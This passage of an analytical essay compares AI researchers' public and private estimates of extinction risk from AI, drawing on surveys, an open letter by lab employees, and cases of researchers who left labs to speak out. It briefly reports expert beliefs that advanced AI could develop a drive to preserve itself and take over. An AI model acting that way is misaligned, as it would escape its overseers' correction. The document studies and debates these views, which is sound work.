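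That's a surprisingly warm response to a book with such a title, but the endorsements can't show that bluntness works better than hedging, because nobody gave a similar group a milder version of the book. Soares also admits that few of the celebrities he emailed replied, and that most people who work in AI declined to comment. Most of the elected officials he approached declined too, although some of them praised the book in private. Those officials are politicians rather than researchers, but they are a fairly clear example of people who sound more neutral in public than in private.

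Soares wants people to state plainly whatever they believe, and someone who thinks the danger is real but modest can do that too. This is harder for a researcher who puts the risk at 25% and also fears that a clumsy attempt to halt AI would make things worse, because they can't honestly say "this should stop" without explaining what kind of stop they mean. Soares worries that such people get so absorbed in the difference between 25% and 90% that they forget to say they find the whole race reckless.

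### The marketing charge

Hubinger's reply was about as blunt as Soares could have wanted, but some listeners took it for advertising. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked, and that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the companies sold shares to the public. In June, Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share sale. According to Nolan, it reportedly hoped to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Warning that a product might end the world implies that it is extremely powerful, and Fortune (2026) notes that sceptics have seen AI companies' earlier warnings as part of an effort to give that impression.

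Before Coxon resigned, Axios reported that Altman had made a similar accusation on a podcast, accusing Anthropic of "fear-based marketing." Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, so he had a commercial reason to say this, and by September he was sounding the alarm himself.

If the charge of marketing is true, Coxon has it backwards, and company staff are calmer in private than in public. But the posts would be poor marketing. The Swedish business site Dagens PS argues in *Anthropic-chefen* that Hubinger's estimate is hard to dismiss as marketing because he is the person assigned to solve the problem, and he presented it as an admission of failure. Hall herself went on to say she would plead with investors not to put money into the company if these were its values. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the builders' own fears while promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which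 would do little to help a company whose business is building more powerful AI.

Anthropic's official response looked more like conventional marketing. The company declined to comment on its employees' posts and, according to TechCentral.ie, stressed the strength of its models' safeguards. The employee who wrote "It's what we've all been saying" did so in a company chat, where investors were not the audience. This makes a coordinated performance unlikely. Anthropic may still have tolerated the posts because it expected to benefit from them, but Hubinger could be sincere either way.

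Nolan points out that both companies will have to disclose risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones, in the prospectuses for their share sales. Investors can sue a company for hiding a risk, so its lawyers have reason to resist soothing language and to list every danger they can think of. A line about human extinction therefore wouldn't show how likely the company's leaders think it is.

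Some of the harshest critics don't accuse the researchers of lying. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport suspects that the companies are driven by an ideology in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. He thinks the immediate danger comes from agents that run for days unsupervised, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He argues that companies could stop developing these agents with almost no effect on their projected revenue, so profit is a poor explanation for why they continue. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own.

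In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men who create machines nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it. He objects that journalists seldom question whether the people who build a technology are the best judges of its future, and he calls Coxon a junior researcher. But Hinton, a senior researcher, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

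Newport and Ball could accept everything Coxon reported about his colleagues' private fears. If those colleagues spoke more openly, the public would better understand what they believe, but in Ball's view it would only be hearing more of the industry's myth.

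## Are the best-known voices more pessimistic than other researchers?

A third view is that most of the researchers the public hears from are about as pessimistic as the rest, whereas both other accounts of the public debate assume they differ. On this view, Hinton, Musk and Amodei give estimates close to the average in surveys of AI researchers, and only a few famous people, above all Yudkowsky and Soares, are far more pessimistic. If this is right, someone who heard only the first three would have a fairly good idea of how worried researchers are.

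Whether the best-known voices are more pessimistic than other researchers depends on which researchers they are compared with. Machine-learning researchers, people who work on AI safety and employees of frontier labs are distinct but overlapping groups. Pollsters know a fair amount about the views of machine-learning researchers, little about those of safety researchers and almost nothing about those of lab staff.

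### What prominent people have estimated

The Axios article with Hinton's, Amodei's and Hubinger's figures also reports that Elon Musk put the risk as high as 20%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic".

Some less famous lab researchers have recently given higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The Czech site SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, a figure he considers absurdly high.

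Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, places the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun at one end of the range, with a P(doom) of effectively zero, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at the other, with 99%.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Time span | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | effectively zero | existential catastrophe | none given | cited in 2025 |
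| Neel Nanda | at least 10% | human extinction | none given | 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | human extinction | ten years | September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | none given | cited in September 2026 |
| Elon Musk | up to 20% | "the risk", apparently of extinction | none given | cited in September 2026 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | none given | 2023 |
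| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | 2025 |
| Geoffrey Irving | about 50% | human extinction | none given | 2026 |
| Marcus Williams | reportedly 70% | human extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | three years | September 2026 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% | existential catastrophe | none given | listed in 2025 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | no percentage | everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence | none given | 2025 |
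| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | existential catastrophe | none given | cited in 2025 |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that Amodei has also given a range of 10–25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole, so the 25% is the top of his range. The best guide to Soares's view is the title of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, but that title is a conditional forecast and doesn't imply any particular figure for the overall risk.

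A list like this has its own selection effect, because it can include only people willing to name a number. It would leave out Dietterich, who declined to answer the 2023 survey, and any famous sceptic who thinks the question makes no sense.

### Whom the pollsters asked

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, which has polled machine-learning researchers since 2016. It collected answers for its latest round in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, Grace's team emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

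Surveys of safety researchers are much smaller. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risks, and 44 answered. In February 2026 the organisers of a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk polled its attendees. Field's survey of 111 experts included some safety researchers, but most respondents were academics. The news site Cybernews polled 103 published AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

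| Survey | Population | Question | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | authors at leading machine-learning venues | chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 to this question; about 14% of those invited took part | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | authors at six such venues | the same | 1,580 in the whole survey; about 10% of those invited replied | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
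| Bensinger, 2021 | people working on long-term AI risk | chance that the future is drastically worse than it could have been, because of (a) too little safety research or (b) AI that doesn't do what its deployers intended | 44 of about 117 (38%) | medians (a) 20%, (b) 30% |
| Leaders' meeting, February 2026 | leaders in AI safety and existential risk | chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 59 who let the organisers share their answers; no response rate | median 25%, mean 34% |
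| Field, 2025 | mostly academic machine-learning researchers | agreement with nine statements about AI | 111 of 1,090 (10%) | 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | published AI researchers | AI progress, risks and pace | 103 | nearly 40% favoured slowing down |

Other expert studies define "catastrophe" so broadly that their results can't be compared with Hinton's or Hubinger's estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of risk from AI. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years under business as usual. Examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, an amount that a single bad hurricane can cause. The ratings can therefore sound far more alarming than Hubinger's estimate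 without reflecting greater pessimism.

### Machine-learning researchers

The third view fits the December 2024 survey fairly well. The mean estimate was 18.3%, which is within Hinton's range and just below the 20% that Musk and Bengio gave. Amodei's estimate is somewhat higher than the mean, and Yudkowsky's is more than five times as high.

A mean can be far from what almost everyone in a group believes. If nine researchers say 5% and a tenth says 95%, the mean is 14%, though none of them gave an estimate close to that. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean was nearly twice the median because a minority with high estimates pulled it up.

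These famous people are more pessimistic than the typical machine-learning researcher, but many researchers are at least as worried as they are. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts pooled the 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Between a quarter and a half of these researchers would therefore be at least as worried as someone who says 20%, and about a quarter would be at least as worried as someone who says 25%, as Amodei does.

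Hinton and Hubinger would probably be further from the middle of the AI Impacts survey if they had answered the same question. The survey asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, while Hinton and Hubinger gave figures for extinction alone. Anyone who puts extinction at 10–20% must put the broader outcome at least that high, and may put it much higher. Christiano's 2023 figures, for example, imply that only about half of AI takeovers would kill most people within ten years.

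Hubinger's figure also covers only a decade, whereas AI Impacts set no time limit. His answer to the AI Impacts question would have to be more than 10%, and could be several times that. Amodei's answer could be below 25%, because his figure also covers milder outcomes.

These comparisons are rough, because researchers' answers depend heavily on how a question is worded. In December 2024 they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave 2098. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, but the answers are 56 years apart, and the researchers who ran the survey don't know why. People whose forecasts vary this much may not have a settled view on whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 20%.

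The rise in the median from 5% to 10% between the two surveys also sounds more dramatic than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group changes its answers. Over the same period the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. The pooled figure for 2024 was also 51%.

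A bigger problem is that the latest survey answers are old. Grace's team collected them 21 months before Hubinger gave his estimate, and AI improved a great deal in between. If machine-learning researchers have become more worried since then, the famous voices are closer to the middle of the field than they appear in these figures. But they could be further from the middle if worried researchers were more likely to answer the survey.

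### How far is far?

Nobody can be more than 10 percentage points below a median of 10%, however strongly they disagree with it. LeCun is 10 points below the median and Yudkowsky is at least 85 points above it, so measuring in percentage points makes LeCun look like a moderate and Yudkowsky like an extremist.

Odds are a fairer way to compare the two sides. The typical machine-learning researcher's 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which are 171 times as high. An estimate equally far from 10% in the other direction would have odds 171 times lower, or 1 to 1,539, which is a probability of about 0.065%. If by "effectively zero" LeCun means less than about 1 in 1,500, he is further from the typical researcher than someone who says 95%.

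Percentage points are the better measure for a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, because the difference between 10% and 95% matters far more to the expected harm than the difference between 10% and zero. Odds are better for judging how much evidence it would take to bring two people to agree. In terms of odds, the famous people the public hears from include outliers on both sides, so the third view is wrong to treat Yudkowsky and Soares as the only ones.

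### The same number, different worries

Two researchers with the same p(doom) can leave very different impressions. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. About a third of all respondents therefore held both views. A journalist who interviewed one of them about their work might never hear about the risk they see.

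Machine-learning researchers also worry more about false information and manipulation than about powerful AI with badly set goals. When AI Impacts asked about the next thirty years, 83% of respondents called the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, a substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% were as concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which just 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

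Portfolio points out that these results are compatible. A researcher can put extinction at 10% and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes, perhaps because deepfakes are already here. The best-known pessimists may therefore differ from machine-learning researchers more in what they choose to talk about than in their estimates. People who hear Hinton discuss extinction would get an estimate roughly in line with other researchers', but they might wrongly conclude that most researchers worry about extinction first.

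Public voices can also be compared with other researchers on how fast they think AI should develop. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman agreed. In the earlier AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers said a faster global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% said a slower one, and 29% said the current pace. Support for a "much slower" pace had grown since the previous survey, but only from 5% to 9%.

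Later polls suggest somewhat more support for slowing down. Tech Brew (2025) reports a survey in which four in ten AI researchers said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. This is weak evidence of support for slowing down, because someone happy with the present pace could also reject "as quickly as possible". The Cybernews poll of October 2026 found nearly 40% in favour of slowing the most advanced systems. In November, Sandle (2026) wrote in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. He may be describing the same poll, since the figures would match if another tenth or so favoured stopping.

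The evidence of a recent shift may rest on about 100 people, who answered a month after Coxon's resignation, when AI's dangers were getting heavy news coverage. They weren't especially pessimistic. According to Playtech, 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, and 29% expected a bad one. Yet 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. A researcher who publicly asks for a slowdown therefore speaks for a large minority of colleagues, possibly most, including many who expect AI to turn out well.

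### Safety researchers

People who work on AI safety are much more worried, so the same famous voices seem typical or even calm beside them. At the leaders' meeting in February 2026, the median estimate was 25%. Hinton, Musk and Bengio are below that, and Amodei is level with it. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, which would put Irving at the upper edge. Nine of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more, and the highest answer was 95%, so even Yudkowsky's estimate would have been close to some of theirs. The lowest answer was 5%, so LeCun would have been further outside the range than Yudkowsky.

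That comparison slightly understates how pessimistic the best-known voices are relative to the leaders, because the organisers asked about human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not just AI. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about and put most of their probability on indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% and saw most of the danger in disempowerment. On Hinton's narrower question, the leaders' median would presumably be lower, perhaps close to his range.

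The people at the meeting, who included leaders in work on other existential risks, may also be a poor sample of safety researchers. One critic thought that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, and guessed that those ideas represent around 30% of thinking on the subject. Another named several groups whose leading thinkers should be there, including MIRI's circle and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought that about half of those groups were decently represented. More people from MIRI would probably have raised the median and more academics would have lowered it, so it's hard to say which way the result is skewed.

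Bensinger's 2021 survey gives some reason to trust the general picture. He used a different list of people, knew how many he had asked, and found medians of 20% and 30%. His questions were broader still, because they also covered futures in which everyone survives but things are drastically worse than they might have been. But both surveys suggest that the typical person in AI safety, and not just the most alarmed people chosen for television, gives a figure in the tens of per cent.

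In a single survey, Field asked safety researchers, academics and industry staff how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers disagreed firmly, with an average of 1.57. Academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff 3.57, so both groups leaned slightly towards agreement.

The gap is wide, but it depends on very few safety researchers. They made up 9.3% of the sample, which would be about ten people out of 111. Field's averages for them on all nine statements are whole numbers divided by seven (1.57 is 11 divided by 7, rounded), so it seems only seven answered this part. Most of the safety researchers also came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which Field belonged to.

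Field's main finding is that experts fall into two clusters. Those in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that future AI won't have its own goals, that people can always switch it off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Those in the other see it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself once it becomes advanced enough. If researchers did divide this cleanly, a famous person's estimate of the risk could match the average and still be far from what almost every researcher believes.

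The division seems looser than that. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, but at a correlation of 0.25, one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many experts also combine views from both sides. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements if everyone answered both questions.

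The least concerned experts also knew the least about AI safety. Some 63% of the sample had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field thinks this unfamiliarity helps to explain their lack of concern. Their lack of concern could also explain the unfamiliarity, because people who find the danger far-fetched have little reason to study it.

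Researchers whose estimates are 25% or higher make up about 26% of the machine-learning authors but at least half of the leaders at the February meeting, where the median was 25%. If a broadcaster picked guests at random from those leaders, on average at least half would give 25% or more, even though the choice didn't depend on worry, employers or media preferences. The guests would fairly represent safety leaders, but not AI experts in general.

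### Staff at frontier labs

Pollsters know least about the opinions of the people at the centre of the dispute. AI Impacts' researchers think their survey probably under-represents frontier labs, which have published less and less at the venues where the team finds contact addresses. The industry group in Field's survey seems unworried, but it apparently had only 14 members and was open to any engineer or researcher who worked on AI in industry.

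*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. Some were from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and others were from universities. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities.

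This is only a hint that lab researchers are more worried than academics. Hubinger and others fear explosive improvement in AI, but someone else could expect it and look forward to it. The interviewers also chose leading researchers, who may not think like the rest of the staff.

Palisade Research has filmed interviews with 22 people and released 12 of them, all with current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nanda's "at least 10%" and Irving's "about 50%" appear in these interviews. Palisade admits, as SMARTmania notes, that its sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and safety teams are over-represented. The only one of the 12 who had worked at Anthropic was Ladish, Palisade's head. The videos show the public a larger number of worried insiders, but not how many of their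 colleagues agree.

The largest body of evidence from inside the labs is the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), whose website lists 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior people such as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. The signatories agreed that there is "a real risk" of AI's abilities growing faster than people can understand or control. They didn't have to say how large the risk is, so a person who puts it at 2% could sign as readily as one who puts it at 60%. Without a count of how many employees had the chance to sign, the number of names also doesn't show what share of the staff agreed.

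An anonymous survey of the labs' safety teams would settle the matter, provided the pollster knew how many people work on those teams and how many of them replied. It could repeat AI Impacts' question, so that the answers can be compared with those of machine-learning researchers, and add Hubinger's question about extinction within ten years. It should also record how senior each person is, to test Samuel Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority.

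The two accounts predict different results. People who think the public hears too much alarm would expect Hubinger to be much gloomier than his colleagues, and he would be if the typical member of a lab's safety team put the chance of extinction within ten years at 2%. If the typical answer were 30%, his statement, one of the most frightening an AI company's employee has made in public, might be milder than what most of his colleagues believe, and Coxon would have been right that fear stays inside the labs.

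## Does greater worry make researchers more likely to speak?

People who think pessimists dominate the public debate usually assume that worry makes researchers speak. A warning is worth more when the danger is greater, so a researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% has more reason to give one than a researcher who puts it at 1%. Timing matters too, because someone who expects superintelligence in forty years can do research for twenty before raising the alarm, while someone who expects it in three has no time to wait. Speaking has about the same personal consequences for both, such as a week of online mockery or colder treatment from colleagues, so the more worried researcher is more likely to decide to speak.

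The argument also requires the researcher to believe that public action would help. Let *p* be a researcher's p(doom) and *r* the share of the danger that they think they could remove by speaking out. They then expect speaking out to lower the risk by *p* × *r*. Suppose one researcher puts *p* at 50% but thinks governments won't act in time whatever anyone says, so they put *r* at one in a million. Another puts *p* at 10% and *r* at one in ten thousand, because she thinks politicians would listen. She expects speaking out to lower the risk by twenty times as much as the first researcher does, even though her p(doom) is a fifth as high.

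Beliefs about the remedy (*r*) can easily matter more than p(doom) because they can vary more. Among people who put the risk at 10% or more, *p* can differ by at most a factor of ten, whereas *r* could differ by a factor of a thousand. For researchers who fear that public alarm would push governments into a race, *r* is negative, so greater worry would make them quieter.

Nobody seems to have tested the argument by comparing researchers' private estimates with their public statements. The best evidence comes from people and organisations that began to speak out and explained why.

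### MIRI turns to the public

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was extremely pessimistic long before it made the public a priority. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. MIRI still aimed most of its outreach at people who might do technical research. If worry were enough to make people address the public, MIRI should have done so earlier.

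MIRI (2024) explained its change of course in a mission and strategy update. Its main research programme, begun in 2017, had "largely failed", as Soares said in 2020, and MIRI had since become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. In 2023 the public and policymakers also took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME* magazine's site for a week, and the US Senate majority leader opened a Senate forum by asking the guests for their p(doom).

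MIRI decided that policy and communication would probably rank above research from then on. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It still expected extinction by default, but wrote that the situation looked "a little less bleak" than it had a year earlier. In its newsletter, MIRI said it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and, relatively speaking, more hopeful about governments agreeing to stop. So it became more outspoken as it became slightly more hopeful, which fits the urgency argument only if that argument includes beliefs about whether a remedy could work.

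Short timelines also played a part. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until artificial general intelligence, and some had found the latest models more impressive than they expected. Nine years is a short time for a research field to mature. Public action only had to look more promising than research, and MIRI admitted that its policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us". By December 2024, MIRI (2024) was calling an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research.

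One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote to the strategy update. She supported a short-term push for regulation but thought that research remained MIRI's greater strength. She wanted stronger technical arguments for government scientists, regulators and decision makers in the labs, while others at MIRI favoured philosophical arguments for the public. Presumably she shared much of her colleagues' worry, since she chose to work there, but she disagreed about what would help.

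All this is MIRI's own account, and a sceptic could say that MIRI needed something else to do after its research failed. Whatever the motive, MIRI now pays people to talk to the public about extinction, and they give up almost nothing personally by speaking. In a field of about 1,100 full-time posts, a few such jobs can noticeably raise the pessimists' share of speakers.

### Three departures from Google

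Geoffrey Hinton's exit from Google in 2023 looks like a clear case of worry leading a researcher to speak. Reuters' *Google AI pioneer says he quit to speak freely about technology's 'dangers'* (2023) quotes him as saying he left so he could discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He had realised that computers could become smarter than people far sooner than he had expected. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs*, he says that chatbots aren't yet more intelligent than us, as far as he can tell, but "I think they soon may be."

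But speaking had also become less risky for Hinton. He was 75, and *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* reports that he considered himself "too old to do technical work". A 30-year-old researcher with the same fears might have risked decades of future work. Hinton's fear grew at about the time he had least to lose, so we can't tell from his case whether the fear or the lower risk made him speak. He also said that Google had acted responsibly, so his departure wasn't a protest against the company.

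Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, went public with his concerns in September 2026. *AI may 'kill us all', says Google DeepMind researcher in exit post* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying he was "extremely concerned by the default trajectory of this technology", which he believed had the potential to kill everyone. He was also optimistic that people could still steer AI safely, and his next job was at BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people in AI safety. His case fits the urgency argument, under which researchers who see a grave danger and a way to reduce it are likely to speak.

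But his timing suggests that he spoke partly because a warning about extinction had become less likely to make a researcher look eccentric than it had been in August. He posted within a week of Coxon's resignation and two days after Amodei called for slower development.

Alex Turner, writing under his online name, turntrout, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, says he resigned in June "because it broke its founding promise by selling AI to the military" with no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying. Because he publicly backed Coxon's account of researchers' fears in September, a reader might assume that he had left out of fear of extinction, but that was not his stated reason.

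Before he quit, Turner tried to change the company from within. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes his 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight that would have let Google make the Pentagon a principled counteroffer. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never got back to Turner, and Google signed the deal a few weeks later. Turner concluded that a "seat at the table" doesn't work. He asked when employees with ethical concerns would ever win a binding provision if they couldn't win one over so clear a red line.

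That is a fair challenge to people who stay at a company to influence it, but it comes from someone whose attempt failed. An employee who talked a company out of a bad contract would have less reason to write an essay about it, and might have to keep it confidential. We know why these three men left only because they told us, and we have no such record for researchers who resign or stay out of fear and say nothing.

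### The argument over influence

In 2025 a forum post urged lab employees who would prefer a ban on dangerous AI to say so publicly, even if they kept their jobs. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind declined in the discussion that followed. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic and that governments would probably implement it badly, so if he campaigned for a policy, he would pick one more likely to happen. He also doubted that a public statement would do any good. He expected that either nobody would notice it, or people inside the company would resent the trouble it caused and he would lose influence there.

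Nanda suggested that people tend to fall into two groups. Those who think a ban is the most important goal have little reason to work in a lab. Those who put more hope in gradual improvements may have good reason to work there, but then they have to avoid annoying the people they need to persuade. An outsider might take their silence for cowardice or corruption, but they may just disagree with the first group about what should be done.

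If he's right, the urgency argument is mistaken about the cost of speaking. For these employees the main cost is influence over the same danger they fear, so it grows with their worry just as the benefit does. Let *i* be the share of the danger that an employee could have removed with the influence they lose, and let *c* be the personal cost, measured on the same scale. Speaking is worthwhile if

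*p* × *r* > *p* × *i* + *c*

When *c* is small, *p* nearly cancels out, and the decision depends on whether *r* is larger than *i*. An employee who puts the chance of doom at 80% and one who puts it at 8% would make the same choice if they agreed on where they could do more good.

This kind of sorting could mislead the public about which policies researchers favour, even if it fairly conveyed how worried they are. Suppose that, in a group of 100 equally worried researchers, half want a ban and work outside the labs, where 30% speak publicly. The other half favour gradual work from inside the labs, where 6% speak publicly. The public would hear from 15 supporters of a ban and 3 gradualists, so five in six of the researchers it heard from would want a ban, although only half of the group does.

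Soares replied that policymakers look to the labs to judge whether the danger is real, and that the labs' silence confuses them. Researchers who keep quiet because they expect no response make a response less likely. He thought the argument held even if a ban wasn't feasible, because officials who understood the danger would still make somewhat better decisions. As an easy way to speak up, he suggested that researchers mention, in a friendly aside during a technical talk, that they would rather everyone stopped. Nanda thought even that might lose them permission to talk to the media.

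In terms of the inequality, Soares thinks *r* is larger and *i* smaller than Nanda supposes, though neither man could measure them. Nanda asked why a handful of employees would matter when Hinton had already said such things, and guessed that no more than about 50 people in the labs would publicly plead for everyone, including their own employer, to be shut down. Soares agreed that 50 might be hard to reach, but thought a dozen respected people in a single lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say. Nanda had some sympathy with that aim but expected an internal memo to achieve it at less risk.

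Other people in the discussion didn't fit Nanda's two camps. One worked at Anthropic on making AI more capable, yet called the world's approach reckless and said that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. This person stayed because they wanted Anthropic in particular to have influence. Another had a fairly low p(doom) but supported a ban because they thought a risk could be too high without being very high. An OpenAI employee opposed a pause, calling dangerous superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity but the odds of disaster in the next few decades tiny. All three wrote publicly, so neither a high p(doom) nor support for a ban was necessary for speaking out.

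### A letter with a thousand names

A year later, far more than 50 lab employees signed a public statement. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total passed 1,200 within two days. However, the letter doesn't test Nanda's guess, because its signatories ask only for help in developing the "technical and governance tools" to pace automated AI development, which is much less than a shutdown.

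The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the open letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) found the letter's language "notably careful and slightly vague". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, argues that the vagueness was deliberate and wise. It let people sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down.

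Nanda signed the letter, writing that a coordinated change of pace might be needed and would take preparation, so it was "obviously good" to have the option. This is consistent with his position in 2025, when he objected to demanding a ban but not to worrying in public. Soares called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but said it was still "softpedaling". He objected especially to its opening statement that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". In his view, experts were really disagreeing about whether the chance of destroying civilisation was 2–20% or more than 90%. He conceded that phrases like "may need" are usually necessary to get people to sign.

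The signatories' personal comments show how much they disagreed despite signing the same letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who was far more alarmed than the letter suggested, wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to slow down to survive. His colleague Dean Ball, quoted by thezvi, didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

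It is harder to say whether fear drove people to sign. Signing required little courage at the companies that supplied most of the names. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports Altman saying that OpenAI helped shape the letter's language. Amodei signed it. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes Anthropic as "glad to see broad agreement", while Meta declined to comment. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their boss, and a few may have signed for that reason.

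A tally relayed by thezvi compares the signatures with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. They may be more worried, as the company's history would suggest, or Amodei's signature may have encouraged them. The percentages are rough, because LinkedIn profiles can be out of date and the staff totals presumably include salespeople and lawyers whom the organisers may never have approached. thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people. So the low percentages don't show that the other 90% or more of staff aren't worried.

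### Safety in numbers

A simple model explains how a joint letter can lead people to speak out who would never do so alone. Suppose each employee has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must speak before they will. Someone with a threshold of zero speaks even if nobody else does. Someone with a threshold of 50 agrees with the message but waits for 50 others, because an employer or a hostile journalist can single out a lone critic much more easily than one name among many.

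Suppose 100 employees privately share the same concern. Five will speak even if nobody else has, 15 will speak once 5 others have, 30 will speak once 20 others have, and the last 50 will speak once 50 others have. The first five speak, which brings in the next 15. That makes 20 speakers, enough to bring in the group of 30, and the resulting 50 bring in everyone else. Now suppose one of the first five would also wait for 5 others to speak. Only four people speak, which is too few to bring in anyone else, so 96 stay silent. The public hears from 100 people in the first case and 4 in the second, even though private opinion is the same in both.

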